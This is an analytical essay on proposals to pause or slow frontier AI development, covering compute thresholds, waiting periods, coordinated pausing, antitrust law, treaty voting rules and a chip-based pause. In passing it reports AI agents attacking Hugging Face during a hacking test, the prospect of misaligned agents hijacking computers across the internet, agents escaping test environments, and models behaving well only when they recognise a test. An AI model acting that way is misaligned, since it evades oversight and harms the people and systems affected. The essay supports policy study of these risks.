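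The companies' scores are hard to compare partly because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same page of code the same overall probability, so that the negative logarithms add up to 80. If one company splits the page into 100 tokens and the other splits it into 80, their models score 0.80 and 1.00, although both predict the page equally well. The companies could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on a test set that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's internal code wouldn't be suitable because outsiders can't see it. Microsoft's head of AI also objected that the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

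Improvements after pretraining are a more serious problem for a safety limit. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from teaching models to reason and from other training after pretraining. A limit set in 2023 a little beyond GPT-4's score could therefore have allowed GPT-5.2. A company facing a limit of 0.70 could also stop pretraining at 0.71 and spend the rest of its computing power on reinforcement learning. The "other measurements" would have to detect these improvements, and they would presumably include the capability tests whose weaknesses made perplexity attractive.

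Successive limits are hard to space because the lowest score a model could reach is unknown. If it were 0.60, a drop of 0.05 would be a quarter of the possible remaining improvement for a model at 0.80, but half for a model at 0.70. Pachocki expects smaller drops in the score to bring larger jumps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger jumps.

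He set neither a first limit nor a date. Without them, no developer can yet break the commitment he proposes.

### The tiers proposed by Altman and Brockman

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman built on Pachocki's idea in a company post, "People must remain in control of the future". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises the two principles they proposed for shared industry standards. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and the second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

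The two principles would stop different models. A well-aligned model that people can monitor could meet the safeguard requirement and still be too far beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control such an AI even if it were perfectly aligned. They would let the limits rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques grow. Altman says society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but he doesn't say how it would decide.

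The developer carries the burden of proof for the safeguard requirement. Altman and Brockman want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI already prepares safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model substantially more capable, according to Altman's September statement in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The November proposal would apply a similar requirement to every leading developer under a common standard.

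How much a developer would have to prove depends on what "sufficient" means. The post concedes that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. If each company judges its own safeguards, one may enter a tier on evidence that another would reject. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. They also give governments no specific role.

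OpenAI said it wanted a common standard because its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable rules. A standard that nobody verifies would leave it in the same position. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a great deal, so it is fairer to treat it as an opening offer than as a finished rule.

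### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably that summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

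He also explained why he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He thought that by 2026 an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. On this argument, the value of a pause depends on what researchers can do with the time as well as on how likely the danger is. Waiting too long for useful models to study is also risky, since those models may be dangerous themselves.

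The September plan had three steps: outside evaluators in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. In the second part, on 30 November, Amodei outlined five elements of a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that regulators could block a release, internal use or training if they found the risk unacceptable. They could also stop a model that reached a capability threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according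 to the essay, as quoted in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This power to block models is much stronger than what officials have under the California and New York laws and, unlike a European recall, it covers training.

The agency would need a test for "unacceptable", and New York's dispute over "unreasonable risk" shows how companies are likely to attack a vague test. It would also have to find out what was happening inside the companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments but asks who would decide whether they were good enough, and thinks a company could game them if it wanted to. He complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping its scaling policy as the real one.

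Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The worry is reasonable after the suspension of Fable 5, but it applies much more strongly to the power to block a model than to the waiting period, which would leave officials less to decide.

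### Why a fixed wait avoids arguments about evidence

Amodei's speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. A developer could not use a much stronger new model to develop future ones for 60 to 90 days, which would give people time to study it. Amodei compares this wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

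The waiting period applies without anyone having to show that the new model is dangerous. It ends on a set date, so the developer can't shorten it by arguing that the model is safe. When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, the company and officials argued about the flaw, the evidence and what would count as a repair. A fixed wait would have avoided those arguments, though they could still have disagreed about whether the model was capable enough to be covered.

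A waiting period also puts a more predictable burden on a developer than an open-ended halt does. The developer can keep using its older models for research, and the restriction alone does not stop it from selling the new one. Since every developer would have to wait, a careful company would fall less far behind its rivals.

The effect grows as AI research speeds up. Suppose the next model takes six months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, the developer could finish any number of models in less than a year. With a 90-day wait after each model, it would finish only two in the first year and at most about four in each year after that. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 a year.

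| Proposal | What triggers the halt | What the developer must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's limit | A shared score, based partly on perplexity | That monitoring has reached an agreed milestone | Developers, by agreement |
| Altman and Brockman's tiers | The next capability threshold | Sufficient safeguards | Developers, under shared standards |
| Amodei's power to block | Unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold without better safeguards | Adequate safety and security | A regulator |
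| Amodei's waiting period | A much stronger new model | Nothing | Nobody, unless an agency extends the wait |

### What a waiting period cannot catch

A waiting period limits how often a stronger model can start helping with research, but not how much stronger each model is. Four modest improvements a year may be manageable when four very large ones are not. The legislature would also have to define "much stronger". If the wait applied only to models that beat the last one by 10 points on some test, a company could train two in a row that each gained 8 without waiting. OpenAI avoided a similar mistake with ChatGPT agent by considering its models' cumulative improvement.

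A waiting period is useful only if people have better tests to run or can learn from watching the model at work. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 90 days of the same tests will give the same reassuring result as one day. If people do find a problem, someone needs the authority to extend the wait, and they will have to argue again about whether the evidence justifies it. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency would have this authority under Amodei's plan.

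A restriction on research use also does not prevent several of the dangers in earlier cases. Thieves could still steal the weights on the first day, and customers could misuse the model if the developer had released it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, which a rule against using them to build their successors would not have prevented. The waiting period could therefore supplement a capability threshold but not replace one.

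### What Anthropic did itself

Amodei announced several voluntary steps with his November essay. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model to make future models more capable. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and delayed full internal use of one model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

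Anthropic delayed pretraining to allow time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had triggered the delay, and Amodei said there was no credible concern that one had occurred. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are useful steps to take during a pause, but the number of issues fixed doesn't show how many serious weaknesses remain.

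Amodei called six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic kept selling its existing models and had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the delay had little immediate effect on its products. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

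Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining begins, so outsiders must rely on the company for both dates. Anthropic promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but it alone decides what would satisfy it. If pretraining starts in January, outsiders won't know whether the work succeeded or the company lost patience.

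The delay had also appeared in Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches reports that the company told investors it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model for more than a month, to protect its weights from theft, and listed this among the risks to the business. The essay presented the delay as a safety measure after Anthropic had already disclosed it as a business risk. The earlier disclosure makes the announcement less new but the delay more believable, because a company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

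The 14-day rule is harder to check than the delay because it exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the company might lengthen the wait, which is now between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one he wants the law to require. Anthropic could have adopted the full period without waiting for Congress, but it would then have borne the burden alone, which is his argument for a law.

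### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could check some of these claims if they worked inside the company. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit are meant to work this way. Anthropic planned to give them access comparable to an employee's, including desks in its offices, badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*.

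In October, Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, whose researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. In November, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders could not have measured this acceleration from published models alone. The finding supports Amodei's concern about self-improvement, and Anthropic did not assemble the evidence by itself.

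The access seems narrower than promised, however. Mowshowitz writes that the companies deserve credit for letting evaluators in, but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators would be unable to report violations in any project the companies withheld.

The evaluators can check and help assess models, advise the company and report what they know, but nothing in the role Amodei described lets them stop a training run or a release. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors can't always stop a transaction either, but they work for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR has no such authority behind it. Under the law Amodei proposes, evaluators could pass their findings to a regulator with the power to block a model.

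Someone with a company badge and laptop could settle part of the argument about the six-week delay by confirming whether a large training run had started and whether staff were using a new model for research during its first 14 days. Anthropic would still decide whether its security was good enough for pretraining to begin.

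## Pauses that need the agreement of rival companies or states

An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability in one of Anthropic's models can't make OpenAI or Google stop work on similar models. *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in which every participating developer pauses when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

### Five steps and four versions

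The scheme runs as follows:

1. Testers check the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under an outside body's supervision.
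5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest making the threshold for resuming stricter than the one for pausing, so that developers would have to pass harder and more varied tests to restart. They describe four versions of the pause, which differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

| Version | Who declares a failure | Who must then stop | Who certifies resumption |
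|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer or a third party | Nobody, though all face public pressure | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | Every developer that signed the contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The one auditor that all of them hire | Every developer that hired it | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor, with a report to the regulator | The developer of the failed model; the regulator asks the others to stop too | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

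The pausing agreement lets the companies losing money from a pause decide when it ends. Alaga and Schuett expect the other developers to want to resume before the one whose model failed. If five developers decide by majority, the other four could vote to resume before anyone understands the failure. If all five must agree, a company that has fallen behind could keep the leaders paused. A contract also has limited force, because a developer can usually break it and pay the penalty.

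Alaga and Schuett consider a mutual auditor the best compromise between what is desirable and what companies might accept, and they eventually want a legal duty. A single auditor would apply the same tests to every developer. If each developer hired its own auditor and any failed test stopped them all, the scheme would be subject to the unilateralist's curse, and a lagging company might even try to fail a test so that it could catch up.

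None of the versions defines a "similar" model. When OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026, a mutual auditor would have had to decide whether Anthropic's Mythos 5 was similar enough to stop as well. A narrow definition would stop one company and leave its closest rival free to continue. A broad definition would require a very reliable test, because a single failed test could halt the whole industry.

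### Why each developer would rather continue

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a system in which governments and developers could decide together to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's Anthropic Institute, compared it to nuclear arms control. They conceded that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a developer that kept going could take the lead (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*). Four months earlier, Anthropic had limited its own duty to pause so that it applies only when the company has a clear lead.

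In this invented example of the incentive, developers A and B have equally dangerous models, and each decides whether to pause. Each cell shows A's payoff for one month, followed by B's.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets one point more by continuing than by pausing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 1 point each, although they would get 4 each if both paused.

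Suppose two rivals, A and B, have agreed to pause if a model fails a test, but only A sees the result. If A pauses and says nothing, B carries on and A gets 0, instead of the 1 it would get by carrying on too. If A announces the failure, B has reason to doubt it, since A would get 5 by persuading B to pause and secretly carrying on. So A does best to hide the result and carry on, as it would have without the agreement, and B can't accuse A of breaking the agreement because it doesn't know that a pause was due.

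If an auditor gives both developers the result, each can treat further training by the other as a breach and resume its own work. Over a ten-month pause, A gets 40 points by keeping the agreement. If A cheats and B finds out after one month, A gets 5 points for that month and 1 for each of the other nine, a total of 14. If B takes eight months to find out, A gets 42, which is more than it gets by keeping the agreement. Each developer must therefore be able to see whether the trigger has been met and whether the other has stopped.

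Given Clark and Favaro's remark about the lead, this arithmetic has a weakness. If a one-month head start gave A a lasting advantage worth more than 26 points, A would cheat even if it expected B to catch it after a month. B's threat to resume also would not deter A in the last month of a pause with a known end date. An agreement may therefore need another penalty, such as a fine large enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

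### Whether rivals may legally agree to slow down

Developers that agree to pause together could break American antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever the reasons for them, and judge others by their effects on competition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an October 2026 analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint promise to slow development could fall into the first group. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested in safety research together but each set its own timetable.

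A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a case about a society of engineers that barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger.

Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers make separate promises, or let an auditor report a failed test so that the companies never discuss a pause with each other, though they added that they weren't antitrust experts. A later case suggests that using an intermediary doesn't guarantee protection from antitrust claims. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit that accuses Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). However,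 the hotels allegedly fed private prices into the software, which is much more suspect than sharing safety tests, and another appeals court had rejected a similar case.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their argument that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down when they endorsed the essay, and that a slowdown would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. Public endorsements are weak evidence of a binding deal, and the companies have since released new models. The case may still deter others from endorsing a real agreement.

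Officials were reluctant to grant an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption at the same time, since they could use both to keep out competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an exemption just to discuss safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

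The Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance instead. The guidance would likely be modeled on a 2014 statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Developers can therefore probably warn each other about a dangerous ability, as in the third step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but they take a much larger legal risk if they also agree to stop.

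Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Many wanted guidance, but guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and supports competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. That is plausible for a short pause that prevents a disaster, but a court would still have to believe that the disaster was likely enough.

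Alaga and Schuett also mention section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. It may be the best existing route to a joint pause, but officials could block the pause by refusing to approve the agreement. A law that required every developer to pause would remove the antitrust problem.

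### What draft treaties would count as a trigger

A national law can bind rival companies but not rival states, which face much the same payoffs as A and B. Researchers have therefore drafted treaties, most of which are based on the computing power used in training, because inspectors can estimate it without judging what a model can do.

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor smaller ones. Scher introduced the idea in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and acknowledged that some of the verification methods might not work.

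In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training above a compute ceiling, and they mention 10²⁵ operations as a figure that regulators often cite. They argue that tests can't find dangers nobody has thought of, so a failed test should not be the main trigger. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) prefer a conditional treaty, under which models above a threshold would undergo audits and a halt would follow only if the risk proved unacceptable.

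| Draft | Trigger for a halt | Main decision left after ratification | Emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Training above a fixed ceiling | Whether to change the ceiling | Any party may act alone on credible evidence of a dangerous breach |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above a ceiling | Where an expert panel should move the ceiling | Hardware could shut down large clusters automatically |
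| Scholefield and colleagues | Unacceptable risk, found by audit | Whether each model passes | A network of national AI safety institutes may order a pause |

If a treaty sets a fixed ceiling, states make the hardest decision once, when they ratify it. A conditional treaty halts fewer harmless models, but states must judge each powerful model separately, and they will tend to defend their own companies.

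A fixed ceiling also needs revising as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering it when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. If the panel needs a two-thirds majority for any change, just over a third of its members can prevent it from lowering a ceiling that has become too high. The treaty could instead let a third of the panel lower the ceiling and require two-thirds to raise it.

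Setting the ceiling close to the danger level leaves little time to react. *AI breakout time* argues that because models already help to build their successors, a state that breaks the agreement from a higher starting point will reach a dangerous ability sooner. This favours MIRI's lower ceiling, though it also prohibits more harmless work.

MIRI's emergency power has the weakest evidence requirement. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty, a party may respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Nobody can veto the response, so a violator can't protect itself by voting against it. But this lets the most alarmed state decide for everyone, and a false alarm could start a war. A standard of evidence that suits a two-week pause in training is much too weak for an attack on another country's data centre.

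### Majorities, vetoes and the default

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the UN Security Council show how much voting rules can affect outcomes. The IAEA's board has 35 members, none with a veto, and takes most decisions by simple majority. In June 2025 it declared Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against. The IAEA can refer such a breach to the Security Council, where a resolution needs 9 of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. In May 2022, 13 members voted for tougher sanctions on North Korea after missile tests, but Russia and China vetoed them.

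Suppose a council of fifteen states must vote on whether to halt a dangerous project. Each state has an independent 80 percent chance of voting for the halt and otherwise votes against it.

| Rule for starting a halt | Chance that the council starts one |
|---|---|
| Simple majority (eight votes) | More than 99% |
| Two-thirds (ten votes) | 94% |
| Nine votes, with vetoes for the United States and China only | 64% |
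| Nine votes, with vetoes for five states | 33% |
| Consensus of all fifteen | 4% |

The real chances of a halt under a veto would probably be lower, because the states most likely to hold a veto also have the most advanced models. But those states might never join a treaty without vetoes. A treaty that halts 64 percent of dangerous projects in its member states is better than one that would halt 94 percent but that those states refuse to join.

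If the halt instead continues until the council votes to lift it, the same table gives the chance that the council lifts it when each member is 80 percent likely to favour doing so. Under a consensus rule, the council would fail to lift a halt that was no longer needed in 96 percent of votes. Whether the halt continues or ends by default therefore matters at least as much as the number of votes required.

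The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran kept permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to block the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed their legality. In an AI treaty, a credible complaint could likewise halt a training run after 30 days unless the council voted to let it continue. To discourage states from using this rule to halt a rival's harmless work, the treaty could require inspectors to confirm specific signs of danger first.

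### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

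An incident channel could give both governments the shared information that the payoff example requires, but only if each reports its own failures honestly, and it wouldn't oblige either to stop anything. Nautilus, a science magazine, reported in its autumn interview with two researchers that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. But thousands of employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

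### A prohibition until scientists and the public agree

The *Statement on Superintelligence* would make a ban the default instead of asking states to agree on when to stop. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published it in October 2025. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably.

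This is a rule-out standard for a whole technology, and the statement doesn't say who could declare that the conditions hold. If "broad" meant 90 percent of the relevant scientists, a minority of just over a tenth could keep the ban in place. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as a relevant scientist. Researchers at AI companies may gain from lifting the ban, but excluding them would remove many of the people who know the systems best.

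Public support is easier to measure, but it doesn't show whether the technology is safe. A poll published with the statement found that 64 percent of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. People might still oppose it after scientists became confident it was safe, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. The statement's supporters can reply that people who would bear the consequences are entitled to refuse for reasons other than safety. A global ban would still need a way to combine the opinions of different countries.

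A harder objection is that nobody can gather direct evidence about a system that nobody is allowed to build. Scientists could study weaker models and test control methods on them, as they do now. But if superintelligence differed too much from those models for the results to carry over, the consensus might never form. The ban would then be permanent in practice, which some signatories would accept and others might not.

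In *AI pause will likely backfire*, AI researcher Nora Belrose puts the burden of proof on advocates of a pause, because societies don't pause most new technologies. Medicines are an exception, since a manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. But drug regulators allow controlled trials, which produce the evidence for approval. A ban on AI development would need a similar exemption for research, narrow enough that nobody could use it to build a superintelligence.

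### Removing the chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause". States would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can only run finished models. Some of the new chips could have an approved model built into their circuits. States would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. People could keep using existing AI, but developers would lack the hardware to train anything much stronger for perhaps ten years.

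The plan relies on the chip industry having very few suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. Training Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, according to William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote the proposal. A company or state that cheated would need to hide a similar number of chips or convince inspectors that they were being used for something else. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds that satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm that a chip factory had shut down.

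The proposal assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has paused. Either could presumably withdraw later, but once the old chips were gone, it would have to make new ones before it could train a frontier model. That would give the others time to respond, whereas under other agreements a government can restart training the same day it changes its mind.

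The pause could continue without anyone having to show that AI was dangerous, and end without anyone having to show that AI was safe. The ten-year figure is an estimate of how long the pause could last, not how long safety research would take. If researchers solved the main safety problems in year three, the parties would need to agree to resume early and then wait for new chips. If the problems were still unsolved in year ten, the parties would need to agree to continue the pause, which might be much harder to enforce by then.

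Three of the authors, writing in Mint, accept that how long a pause can last depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued through a ten-year pause, a model that now takes 100,000 chips to train would take about three. The pace would probably slow, since researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments. If the requirement halved only every two years, a cheat would still need about 3,100 chips after ten years, which inspectors might find.

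Efficiency gains could also make the end of the pause dangerous. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers who keep improving their methods during any pause may make a sudden leap when it ends. In the slower case, ten years of gains would let the same chips do the work of 32 times as many. The parties could reduce the leap by restoring training capacity gradually.

Another objection is that owners may use inference chips for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that they could probably adapt some current ones without much effort. Preventing this would require new chips designed to be bad at training, which might take one to four years to develop. In the meantime, states would need to find and monitor existing training chips. Fithian thinks buyers' tax and sales records would reveal most of them, though he says the tools for verifying how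 people use the chips still need work.

The pause would leave existing dangers in place. Criminals could still misuse a model such as Astra, and its agents could still break out of a test environment, because both require only running an existing model. The paper also warns that today's leading developers could become "privileged monopolists" if no new competitor can train a rival model. Regulators could limit their prices, but whoever approved models for the new chips would gain great power over the market.

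Critics doubt that any such treaty would hold. The Washington Free Beacon points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and credits American military protection with most of the restraint elsewhere. The hardwired pause proposal cites the same history as encouraging. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and there are nine today. That record is impressive for nuclear weapons, but if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, even one violation of an AI treaty would be too many.

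Belrose's strongest objection is that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause could lead to permanent tyranny. As long as training takes 100,000 chips, inspectors can concentrate on a few factories and data centres, and ordinary people would hardly notice the inspections. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point at which training runs become too small to detect. As training efficiency approached that point, keeping the pause in force would require governments to watch much smaller groups of chips, and eventually individual researchers. The parties could agree in advance on the smallest cluster that inspectors may monitor, and let the pause lapse when monitoring within that limit no longer prevents dangerous training.
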